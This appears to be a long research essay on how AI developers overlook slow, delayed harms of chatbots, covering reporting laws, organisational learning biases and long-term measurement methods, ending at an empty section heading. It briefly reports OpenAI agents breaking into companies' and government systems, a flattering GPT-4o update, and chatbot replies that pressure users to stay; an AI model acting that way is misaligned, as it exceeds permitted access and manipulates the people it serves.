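OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. A small group could be in trouble without raising this average much. If 1% of teenagers used ChatGPT for six hours a day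 and the rest for ten minutes, the average would be 13.5 minutes.

Most of the allegations concern acute harm, but Florida's complaint also includes cognitive decline, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. A suit can therefore draw attention to a slow harm, though the state still has to find evidence for it. Even if the states win, the rulings might not show how common the harms are. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so the courts will have to consider what OpenAI told the public as well as what happened to its users.

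### What must developers report by law?

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", which it defines more broadly.

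| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Would gradual harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Almost never |
| RAISE Act | Closely similar incidents | 72 hours | Almost never |
| EU AI Act | Incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | Without undue delay | Sometimes, if it ends in death or serious illness |

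SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot made a million people slightly lonelier, nobody would have to report it, because there would be no single incident and no serious injury. A death like Adam Raine's would probably not qualify either. The American laws are meant to warn governments about disasters such as AI-assisted attacks, so an absence of reports under them would be very weak evidence about the everyday effects of chatbots.

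The EU's definition covers incidents that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to, which could include a suicide or a psychotic breakdown after months of conversations. But as with any other report, the developer would first have to learn of the case and accept that its model might have contributed. Lost skills and weaker friendships would rarely amount to serious harm to health, and Nora's penalty would be too small to count as serious harm to property.

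### Could a reporting system for AI do better?

Gailmard and colleagues studied 11 American reporting systems in fields such as medicine, aviation and computer security, and used them to design one for AI. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, while users and other companies could report lesser harms voluntarily. Officials would revise the list as they learned more and send reports about medical AI, for example, to the FDA's existing systems. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a summary of the proposal, argues that such a system needn't require a new agency or huge spending.

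Gailmard and colleagues recommend a short list of incidents that must be reported, because broad or vague rules would swamp officials with trivial reports. That seems right, since hundreds of millions of people get wrong answers from chatbots every week. But a short list would leave slow harms to voluntary reporting, which works worst for those harms. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary systems suffer from under-reporting and incomplete information, even when the law protects people who report.

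Legal protection would matter a great deal to developers. Pilots who report a safety problem to NASA's aviation system get some immunity from penalties, so they have a reason to admit mistakes. OpenAI is defending itself against dozens of lawsuits, and any report it files could become evidence in a later one. Protecting companies that report would probably bring in more information, but protection that is too broad could prevent injured users from winning compensation.

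A reporting system could still reveal kinds of harm that nobody had thought to measure. If a hundred people independently described the same gradual change, researchers would know what to look for. Reports would be more useful for detecting slow harms if they included when the person began using the chatbot, which versions they had used and when the problem started, as well as the date of the report.

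## In which direction do developers' beliefs drift, and do they correct themselves?

Missing evidence can make a product look better or worse than it is, because developers miss late benefits as well as late harms. Let H be all the harm a product eventually does and B all the benefit, measured in the same unit. Let F_H and F_B be the shares of each that the developer can see so far. The true net effect is B − H, while the visible net effect is B × F_B − H × F_H. The visible effect differs from the true one by

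error = H(1 − F_H) − B(1 − F_B)

The harm the developer can't see is H(1 − F_H), and the benefit it can't see is B(1 − F_B). Its belief is too favourable when the unseen harm is larger than the unseen benefit, and too unfavourable when the unseen harm is smaller.

The table applies the rule to two invented products. The companion chatbot is enjoyable from the first evening but slowly draws some users away from their friends. The strict tutoring program frustrates students immediately, and most of what they learn becomes useful later.

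| | Companion chatbot | Strict tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm (H) | 10 | 4 |
| Total benefit (B) | 12 | 10 |
| Harm visible so far | 20%, or 2 | 90%, or 3.6 |
| Benefit visible so far | 90%, or 10.8 | 30%, or 3 |
| Apparent net effect | 8.8 | −0.6 |
| True net effect | 2 | 6 |
| Error | 6.8 | −6.6 |

The companion's developer thinks its product is more than four times as good as it is, and the tutor's developer will probably withdraw the tutor even though it is the better product.

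If a developer sees the same share of harm and benefit, it gets the size of the net effect wrong but not the sign. If it sees half of each, for example, the product looks half as good or half as bad as it is. Unequal shares can reverse the sign. If a developer sees 90% of the benefit and 20% of the harm, a product can do up to 4.5 times as much harm as good and still look beneficial.

A developer can also miss most of the harm and still undervalue its product. Suppose a product does 1 unit of harm and 20 of benefit, and the developer again sees 20% of the harm and 90% of the benefit. It misses 0.8 units of harm and 2 units of benefit, so it underestimates the product's net benefit by 1.2 units.

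No common unit measures both Nora's tax penalty and an hour saved on a spreadsheet, and developers don't know what share of the harms or benefits they can see. The rule is useful mainly as a reminder to ask about unseen benefits as well as unseen harms.

### What departures, ratings and reports add

Departures and unreported harms also reduce the visible shares. Other errors add harms or benefits that aren't real. A family may blame a chatbot for an illness it didn't cause, and Nora's thumbs-up credited the chatbot with a benefit she never received. If K is the benefit wrongly credited to the product and M is the harm wrongly blamed on it, the rule becomes

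error = H(1 − F_H) − B(1 − F_B) + K − M

| What affects the evidence | Example | Developer's view of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Harm arrives later than benefit | Nora's tax bill | Too favourable |
| Benefit arrives later than harm | Strict control of blood sugar in diabetes | Too unfavourable |
| Harmed users leave | People who quit after bad advice | Too favourable |
| Helped users leave | Job-seekers who find work | Too unfavourable |
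| Users approve of bad answers | Flattering advice about a quarrel | Too favourable |
| Users dislike good answers | Correct but expensive payroll advice | Too unfavourable |
| Few people report slow harms | Losing touch with friends | Too favourable |
| People blame the product for unrelated harm | An illness that began before anyone used the chatbot | Too unfavourable |

Several of these usually apply at once, and one large error can outweigh several small ones. Fast growth in users makes the first two worse.

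Developers probably judge general-purpose chatbots too favourably more often than too harshly. The main benefits, such as an explanation, a draft or working code, usually arrive during the conversation, and the user notices them. Developers could easily underrate medical software that prevents cancers years later. A developer can also be wrong in both directions about one product. After a month of alarming news stories, for example, it might overestimate how many suicides its chatbot causes while underestimating how much loneliness it causes.

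### Why experience may not correct the error

Later experience may not correct these errors. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, argue that organisations learn best from results that appear soon and nearby. They get better at whatever produced those results and do more of it, and they tend to overlook long-term effects, effects elsewhere, and failures. An AI developer could likewise overlook harms that take a year to appear, harms to people like Nora's assistants, and users who have left.

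One of Levinthal and March's examples is nuclear safety. If a plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, about 90% of engineers who work there for ten years will never see one, and many will overestimate their ability to prevent accidents. Levinthal and March think most scientists, by contrast, underestimate their chance of a major discovery because they have never made one. A developer with a billion users will see many harms that are rare for each person, so overconfidence is mainly a problem for disasters that would affect many people at once.

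Levinthal and March also argue that small repairs can reduce the pressure on the people who could make larger ones. If junior staff deal with each complaint, their managers have less reason to change the product. This may have happened to the report Allan Brooks sent to OpenAI's support team. Customers can also reduce the pressure by working around a product's faults or leaving, and those who leave may be the most demanding. Levinthal and March's paper offers arguments and examples but no measurements, so it can't show how strong these tendencies are.

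*Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, by Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, uses a simulation to study the effect of delay. A factory manager divides workers' time among production, maintenance and improving the process, and adjusts the division after seeing how much the factory produces. The paper tests four methods of learning, from repeating whatever worked before to statistically analyzing all past results. Without delays, all four reached between 94% and almost 100% of the best possible output.

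The researchers then delayed the effect of the most valuable activity by up to 16 periods, while the manager still assumed it was immediate. As the delay grew, all four methods eventually did worse than choosing a division at random and never changing it, which achieved 74.5% of the best output. Moving workers from improvement to production raises output at once but lowers it later, so the manager learns to do too little improvement. The manager often settled on a poor division and stopped experimenting, because small changes in any direction seemed to make things worse.

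A developer could make the same mistake if it moved staff from studying long-term effects to making its chatbot more appealing. Usage might rise within weeks, and if a problem appeared two years later, the developer might have no reason to connect it with that decision.

The later version of the study, *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (2009), found that all four methods succeed when the manager knows how long the delays are, so the trouble comes largely from misjudging the delay. The simulated manager never tries to work out the true delay. A sensible person might, but the researchers argue in the earlier version that this would be hard. Experience gives the manager no direct sign that a delay exists, and a manager who believes they have found the best division has little reason to look for a delay.

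Real people also struggle with delays. Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, ran two experiments in which people managed a simulated service firm. Longer delays pushed both experienced managers and other participants towards strategies that produced quick results. The managers were more confident in their initial beliefs, and did worse than the others when those beliefs didn't fit the task. An AI company's leaders may therefore be no better than newcomers at recognising a slow harm, especially if they have seen many quick fixes succeed.

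### Withdrawn features and retained ones

What a developer learns about a feature also depends on whether it keeps the feature. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe the hot stove effect, a bias against options that at first look worse than they are. Someone who abandons an option gets no more evidence about it, so a mistaken bad impression can last indefinitely, whereas people usually discover that a good impression was mistaken because they keep using the option.

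Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias remains even if a bad start reduces the number of later trials without ending them. In his example, an option's results average zero but vary from one trial to the next. The learner sees two results, then collects ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it is negative.

If the first two results average +1, ten further results averaging zero bring the overall average down to 1/6. If the first two average −1, one further result of zero brings it only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad starts change the final estimate more because fewer results follow them. If the results have a standard deviation of 1, the learner's final estimate is −0.14 on average, and about 59% of learners end with a negative estimate.

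Learners who use Bayes' theorem to allow for sample size are right on average. But Denrell proves that, under standard assumptions, most of them end up too pessimistic if good early results lead them to collect more evidence. The average is still right because a minority are too optimistic by a larger amount.

The bias reverses if bad results lead to more investigation. If the learner collects ten more results after a bad start and one after a good start, the average estimate is +0.14. Safety teams often investigate features that attract complaints and leave the rest alone, so they will discover many of their false alarms but few of their false reassurances. Whether a company becomes too pessimistic or too optimistic therefore depends partly on whether it stops or investigates after bad news.

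The direction of drift also depends on how long harms take to appear. Suppose a developer tries 100 features, half of which do more good than harm, and judges 80% of each group correctly from early evidence. It mistakenly withdraws 10 good features and keeps 10 bad ones. It will probably never discover its mistakes about the good features, because nobody is using them. If the harm from the bad ones appears within its observation window, it will eventually withdraw those too, and its only remaining mistakes will be too pessimistic.

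By then the bad features may have reached many more users. If the harm appears only after the observation period ends, the developer keeps all 10.

The hot stove theory assumes that people who keep using something learn what it is like, which corrects any excessive optimism. But developers who observe a released model only briefly may never learn of harms that appear late. Their excessive optimism can then last as long as excessive pessimism would, and affect many more people. In 2025, for example, OpenAI kept the version of GPT-4o that it restored in service for far longer than the version it withdrew.

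Developers can also easily miss benefits that appear late. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found formal, distant chatbots more engaging over time. A developer that withdrew such a chatbot after a disappointing first week would never learn that it becomes more engaging.

Missing evidence only partly explains why bad impressions last. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* reports an experiment in which people chose repeatedly between options, one of which gradually got better or worse. In the second part of the task, people who saw only the results of their own choices picked the better option 44% of the time when the changing option was improving and 67% when it was getting worse. When people also saw the results of the option they hadn't chosen, the figures were 52% and 64%. The extra information roughly halved the gap, from 23 percentage points to 12.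 If a feature that was dangerous with an old model is safe with a new one, a company may be slow to accept this even after seeing the data.

Bad experiences can also affect how executives manage a company years later. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of the research, describes a 2016 study by Dittmar and Duchin, which found that chief executives and finance chiefs borrowed and invested less if they had previously worked at companies that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks. They may have become too cautious, or they may have learned something true about risk that luckier executives had not.

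Developers can correct some of this pessimism by watching competitors. If a rival keeps a feature that the developer withdrew, and the feature becomes popular, the developer may try it again. Watching competitors is less likely to correct excessive optimism, because a rival's popularity is much easier to observe than the late harm its product causes. Rivals that failed may also have disappeared, which creates survivorship bias. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* shows that risky practices can look successful among surviving companies even if they don't improve performance overall.

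A developer could also react more slowly to bad early results. Denrell and March found that slower learning reduces the bias against options that start badly, but makes people more likely to persist with options that are bad in both the short and the long run. A developer that gave every disappointing feature a year would keep some good ones it would otherwise have dropped, but would also expose users to the bad ones for longer.

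### Mistakes and incentives

A developer that knows its observation window is short can avoid being misled by treating a first month without observed harm as almost no evidence about harms that take a year to appear. It may still release the product, because other people would bear most of the harm.

In an invented example, a company that releases a product now instead of waiting a year for better evidence would cause an expected $200 million of avoidable harm. Waiting would cost the company $100 million in revenue and its users $50 million in lost benefits. Waiting is better overall, because it costs $150 million and avoids $200 million of harm. But if lawsuits and lost customers make the company pay for only a tenth of the harm, releasing now costs it $20 million and waiting costs it $100 million, so it has a financial reason to release the product now even if its beliefs are accurate.

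Competition strengthens this incentive, because a rival may win the users while the company waits. It also lets the company argue, sometimes correctly, that the rival's product would have done the same harm anyway.

Developers acknowledge some of these pressures. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, states that competition "drives progress" and that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but it also argues for limits on superintelligence. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman argued in September that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the greater focus on safety to have drawbacks but thought it would be worth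 it.

Developers sometimes accept delays despite commercial pressure. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays probably cost it money. However, they are meant to reduce the dangers of more powerful models, and 14 days would be far too short to reveal most slow harms to users.

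Incentives can also change what people believe. Levinthal and March argue that confident organisations reinterpret their results favourably, and that people describe past events in ways that assign or avoid blame. An executive whose bonus depends on user growth may sincerely come to believe that users who return are happy. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this executive from one who suspects harm and releases the product anyway, because both make the same decision.

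There is little direct evidence about developers' private beliefs, and their public statements also have to reassure customers, regulators and investors. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is a rare inside account based on more than two dozen sources who fear that AI's power is growing faster than people's ability to control it. But their fears concern models that the companies haven't released, not the late effects of those already in use. The *New York Times* interviews with OpenAI employees cover one company and mostly one year. There seems to be no published set of private forecasts in which developers estimated a released model's effects a year ahead and someone later checked the estimates. Any claim about the direction of developers' errors therefore rests mainly on the evidence they receive and the incentives they face.

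### Can gradual release correct the error?

OpenAI responds to uncertainty with what it calls iterative deployment, releasing a series of gradually better models and learning from the use of each one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect a sudden leap to artificial general intelligence (AGI). To prepare for this, it treated existing models with more caution than their abilities seemed to require, which is why it at first withheld GPT-2. The company now expects progress in many steps, so that it can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. If so, it argues, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual release also gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner.

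Altman repeated the argument at a conference on 18 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of several companies and government bodies. He called the break-ins lessons and said facing reality was the only way the company knew to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of a *New York Times* report.

OpenAI's experience supports part of this argument. After two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3 and later models, the company concluded that it had learned far more about safety and misuse from real use than it could have from research alone. People often misused the models in ways other than those OpenAI had feared most, so a company that relied only on its own predictions would have prepared for the wrong problems. A developer that withholds a model also can't learn about its late effects, since those appear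 only after people have used it.

Gradual release works best for harms that are fast, visible and reversible, such as the worst of the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It is much harder to catch slow harms this way. Suppose a developer gives a model to 10,000 people and increases the number tenfold each month unless something goes wrong. After four months, 100 million people have it. A harm that appears within a week can show up among the first 10,000 users, but one that takes six months first appears two months after the model has reached 100 million. To catch the slower harm before expanding the release, the developer would have to stay at 10,000 users for six months, which is longer than many models last before a new version replaces them.

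The harm also has to be visible. Even if the developer waited six months, a small increase in loneliness among 10,000 people would produce few complaints, and the developer might take that as a sign that it was safe to expand.

A developer also can't always reverse a release. Once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't recall the copies. Even a chatbot that the developer runs itself becomes harder to withdraw as people grow attached to it, as some did to GPT-4o. Withdrawing a model also can't undo a death, and some of those harmed while developers learn never agreed to take part, such as the companies whose systems OpenAI's agents entered.

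OpenAI acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems" and expects that some models may be too risky for general release. It might test those models in controlled settings or offer them only to trusted users. This would expose fewer people to harms that develop slowly, but OpenAI would still have to follow those people long enough to see the harms.

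## How can a developer learn about effects that arrive late?

To learn about a late effect, a developer has to find out what happened to people after the chat, and usually has to compare them with similar people who used another version or no chatbot. If the developer can't wait for the effect to appear, it can try to predict it from something measurable early on.

### Finding former users

A developer can choose former users at random and contact them by email, phone or post, much as health workers in Zambia traced lost HIV patients. Suppose it reaches 1,000 people and 60 report a certain harm. The rate among them is 6%, with a margin of error of

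1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) ≈ 1.5%

The rate among all former users is then probably between 4.5% and 7.5%, as long as the people it reached are typical.

The people a developer reaches may differ from those it misses. Suppose it tries to contact 2,000 people, reaches 1,000, and finds that 6% of them were harmed. The rate among all 2,000 could be as low as 3%, if none of the missing people were harmed, or as high as 53%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely. But even if the developer could be sure that the rate among the missing people was between 3% and 12%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 4.5% to 9%, before allowing for chance.

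Emailing 10,000 more people would shrink the margin of error but not the uncertainty about people who don't answer, since many of the 10,000 wouldn't answer either. The developer would learn more by choosing 200 of the 1,000 people who didn't answer at random and trying much harder to reach them, with repeated calls and a payment. If it reached 160 of them and 16 had been harmed, the estimated rate among those who didn't answer would be about 10%, and the combined estimate would be 8%.

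The wording of the question also matters. "Did our chatbot harm you?" would reveal Nora's bill only if she remembered where she got the idea about contractors. "Has the tax office billed you for unpaid payroll tax this year?" would reveal it too, but also bills unrelated to chatbots, so the developer would need to know how often similar employers who never used one get such bills. Tracing former users can show that they are worse off than those who stayed, but not why. It is also impossible if the developer has no contact details for them, as when people use its model through another company's app.

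Tracing is cheap for a large company. At an assumed $50 a person, 2,000 people would cost $100,000.

### Asking the same users again

To collect hindsight ratings, a developer can pick conversations at random when they happen, whether or not the user rated them. Later, the developer can show each user the same question and answer and ask what the user did and how it turned out.

The developer would have learned about Nora's tax bill by following up in December, but in June she would still have been content. A developer that doesn't know how long a harm takes to appear can randomly assign conversations to a follow-up after one month, six months or a year. Each user answers only once, and comparing the groups shows roughly when opinions change. If 80% of users approve after a month, 78% after six months and 65% after a year, most of the drop comes in the second half of the year.

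Developers can't measure effects such as loneliness by rating a single answer. Mitchell and colleagues, whose team includes researchers at Google, recommend periodically giving users questionnaires that psychologists have validated and comparing the results with records of their chats. Having an AI model estimate loneliness from what users type would be cheaper, but users may feel low without mentioning it, and the paper warns that such estimates are only weak approximations.

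Repeated surveys have other weaknesses. People may talk to a chatbot differently when they know that researchers will read the conversation, and those willing to take part may not be typical users. Their goals can also change, so someone who got help with a novel in January may value that help less in December because they have given up writing. Some users never learn that an answer was wrong, like the Claude users who acted on false beliefs and still approved of its answers. Users also can't say how they would have felt without the chatbot, so the developer needs a comparison group.

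### Keeping comparison groups for longer

A developer can extend an A/B test by keeping a random share of users on the old version for months or years. Sigerson and colleagues report that at least seven online platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more, and that some of the results reversed. When Facebook began sending people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first, but more than the comparison group after a year. YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. A company that stopped either test early would probably have dropped a change its users came to prefer.

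Comparison groups can last a long time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms kept some users on feeds sorted mostly by date, and that these users still spent much less time on the platform months or years later.

In a long test, people in the two groups differ both in what they see today and in what they have got used to. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated these two differences. For about three months, two groups of people saw different selections of search advertisements. Then both groups saw the same advertisements. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from their earlier experience.

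This method gives a result only when the test ends, so Google added another group, drawn afresh each day from people who normally saw the ordinary advertisements. For that one day, the group saw the same new selection of advertisements as people who had been seeing it for weeks. By comparing the two groups, Google could see the habit forming while the test was still running.

In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) conclude that the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked changed how they responded to later ones. People who had seen poor advertisements learned to ignore them, and those who had seen good ones clicked more. The effect was strong on phones, and Google cut the number of advertisements in mobile search by about half over two years. A short test might have supported showing more advertisements.

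An AI developer could look for dependence or lost skills in the same way. Researchers would give two groups different versions of a chatbot for three months, then give both groups the same version, or a task to do without a chatbot, and compare them. The experiment in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks used a similar idea.

During a long test, engineers have to keep an old version running and some users miss out on a better one. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies usually end a test early when the effect is very good or very bad, and that they are especially likely to drop obviously bad changes. Companies therefore know less about how harmful effects develop over time than about how beneficial ones do.

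### Linking records

With consent, a developer can learn about some outcomes from tax, school or medical records, without a survey. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses data from GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to a group that could take part and 1,040 to a group that could not, then followed both for nine years through the unemployment insurance database. Over that time, the employment rate averaged 6.4 percentage points higher in the group that could take part.

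For a chatbot, volunteers would agree to have their records linked before the developer randomly assigned them a version. If the developer asked afterwards, users of one version might be more willing to agree, and the groups would no longer be alike. A hospital network or statistical office could then match the names without seeing any chats, and return only totals for each group, so the developer would never see anyone's medical file. Mitchell and colleagues also favour "dynamic consent", which lets people change their minds during a study.

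Records contain only what an official wrote down, such as Nora's penalty, an exam mark or a hospital stay, so they would not include a neglected friendship. Random assignment keeps the comparison between versions fair, but volunteers may differ from other users, so the result may not apply to people who refused to take part.

### Predicting late effects from early ones

A *surrogate* is an early measurement used to predict a later outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, may measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Athey and colleagues combine several early measurements into one prediction, which they call a surrogate index.

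The method needs two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that has recorded early measurements but not the late outcome. The other comes from people whose early measurements and late outcomes are both known, although nobody randomly assigned them to anything. Researchers use the second set to work out

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

which is the average late outcome Y among people with early measurements s and background characteristics x. They then calculate this prediction for everyone in the experiment and compare the averages of the two groups.

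Suppose in old data, each extra hour a week with a chatbot in the first month goes with 0.3 points more loneliness a year later, and each hour less with friends goes with 0.5 points more. A new version adds one hour a week of chatbot use and reduces time with friends by 0.4 hours. The predicted effect is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.5 points more loneliness a year later.

The prediction is right only if three assumptions hold. The experiment must compare similar groups, which random assignment ensures. The link between early and late measurements must be the same in both sets of data. And once you know a person's early measurements, knowing which version they used must not help you predict the late outcome. If the new chatbot also makes friends' advice seem disappointing, and that leads to loneliness without changing either early measurement, the prediction will miss that effect. Researchers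 can't test this last assumption with only these two sets of data, because neither records both the version and the late outcome.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN by pretending not to know the late results for Riverside. They learned the link between early and late employment from three other places in California. The table compares their predictions with those made by assuming that the average effect so far would last. The true effect was 6.4 points.

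| Early data used | Assuming the effect so far lasts | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The index came very close to the nine-year result with 18 months of data, but it captured only about a sixth of the effect with three months. An AI developer with two weeks of data shouldn't expect an index to predict much about the following year.

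The method has had mixed results elsewhere. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested it on nine long trials in development economics. It underestimated beneficial effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and they attribute this partly to missing surrogates. For the same reason, a developer would underestimate a harm that none of its early measurements captured.

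The index can also err in the opposite direction. Suppose that students who do well in their first month with a tutoring app often get a human tutor later. In old data, early progress will seem to lead to excellent exam results, but the human tutors will be responsible for part of that effect. The index will therefore exaggerate the benefit of a version that speeds up early progress. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes this problem and proposes a correction.

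The Netflix figure of 95% agreement between short and long tests can also hide many missed effects. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of tests to predict results at 63 days. The predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day results clearly supported. Both figures can be true if most changes have little effect. If 100 of 1,000 changes are worth launching, and a prediction misses 30 of them and wrongly approves 20 others, it is right 95% of the time.

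A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once a company tries to improve the surrogate itself. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave the example of a platform that finds that people who are active after seven days are usually still active after 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every seventh day, more people will be active on day seven, but they may be no more likely to stay. An AI developer that trains a model to get fewer user complaints could run into the same problem.

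### When a good surrogate led doctors astray

In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that the reasoning was plausible because these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives. It enrolled people whose extra beats the drugs had already made less frequent.

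After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. The patients who took the drugs had fewer extra heartbeats, the surrogate measure, but died more than twice as often. The drugs must have harmed the heart in some way that the early count of extra beats didn't capture.

Other early signs wouldn't have helped much, since non-fatal problems such as fainting and new heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. Doctors found out only because the trial counted deaths and had a placebo group.

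CAST doesn't prove that surrogates are useless. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the trial's result too broadly, to people with heart conditions it hadn't studied. A surrogate that works for one kind of product change may likewise fail for another. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", and recommend checking surrogates against at least a few such experiments.

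### Watching for patterns across conversations

Developers can also look for problems that build up over several conversations. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation might reflect curiosity, but one mention a week for ten weeks is more worrying. A system that counts messages and ignores their dates would produce the same result in both cases.

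Since May 2026, ChatGPT has been able to carry notes between conversations, which is a step toward detecting effects that arrive late. In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. They may help in a crisis, but they wouldn't reveal someone's growing dependence on a chatbot.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft team's detectors for problems that develop slowly. The detectors look for eight kinds of behaviour in a chatbot's replies, including claiming to have emotions, asking the user to stay because the chatbot would miss them, presenting itself as better than human company, and promising to agree whatever happens. A simple program picks out suspicious replies and a language model then checks them. On test replies that a person had labelled, 86% of the system's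 flags were correct and it found 76% of the real cases, averaged across the eight behaviours.

In a sample of ordinary conversations, the system flagged each behaviour in at most 0.2% of replies. In conversations from a study of people with chatbot-related delusions, it flagged 14.9% of replies for at least one behaviour. After a reply showed one of these behaviours, the next reply was about four to seven times as likely as usual to show the same one.

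These patterns are not yet evidence of harm. A lonely person who asks a chatbot every night if it loves them would produce a cluster of flags even if the answers didn't make them lonelier. Akpinar and colleagues say that researchers still have to find out which patterns predict bad outcomes for users. They could survey a random sample of users with many flags and a similar sample with none, then survey both groups again six months later. Until someone does that, a fall in flags is only a surrogate for a fall in harm. A developer could reduce flags by training its model to avoid certain phrases, while users became just as dependent as before.

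### Privacy, changing models and delay

To study late effects, a developer must keep some information that privacy rules require it to delete. The people researchers most need to follow, such as those in a mental health crisis, would also suffer most from a leak. Someone who left a chatbot because it hurt them may not want its developer to contact them. Akpinar and colleagues suggest analysing only the chatbot's replies, not the user's messages, and never using the resulting flags to judge individuals. Leaving out the user's messages gives limited protection, because a reply that begins "I'm sorry your husband hit you" reveals almost as much as the message it answers.

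A developer can estimate how common a slow harm is by studying a sample of users. It would learn more from a few thousand volunteers who have given informed consent than from automated surveillance of a billion people, because researchers can ask the volunteers how they are doing. Surveillance of everyone makes sense only when the aim is to intervene in emergencies.

Models also change quickly, so a one-year study of a single version will often describe a product that no longer exists. But developers can study a feature that persists across versions, such as memory, a warm personality or a habit of recommending professional advice. Both groups would get every new model and differ only in that feature. Sigerson and colleagues note that many long tests also let the tested version evolve, so the result combines the effects of a series of changes and can't show which one mattered. That combined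 effect may still be more useful to a developer who wants to know whether using its chatbot for a year harms people.

Long studies keep useful products from the public only if the developer has to wait for the results before release. Most of the methods above work after a release, so they don't delay it. Waiting is easier to justify when a harm would be severe and hard to reverse, because studying it after the release would mean letting it happen first.

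*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that outside evaluators should monitor products after release, because developers have a commercial reason to test whether a product is ready to launch instead of looking as hard as possible for failures. It also recommends examining different age groups separately, which affects how large a study needs to be. If 3% of users are over 75, a random sample of 1,000 users would include only about 30 people in that group, too few to notice most harms.

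### Stating how long anyone watched

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) proposes that every safety claim state what its evidence covers. A developer would list the answers and patterns of use it tested, the people it tested them on, the settings it used, and how long it followed those people. A product meant for regular personal advice or companionship would need evidence about long-term use, while a tool for a single limited task would need less.

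The first part of the proposal would be easy to adopt and have an immediate effect. When Sam Altman wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health issues, the company would have had to add that the latest update had been in general use for at most 11 days. Readers could then have judged how much weight to give the claim. Such statements should also include how many people dropped out, which Li and colleagues don't mention, because a year of follow-up means little if 70% of the participants left.

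Matching the evidence to the intended use is harder. Li and colleagues don't say how long is long enough or who would decide. If nobody requires a longer follow-up, a company could honestly report one of only two weeks. A company could also describe its chatbot as a work tool and avoid studying companionship, even if millions of people use it for that. It would be better to match the evidence to how people actually use the product, which a developer can estimate from its own records.

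### A monitoring plan for a payroll assistant

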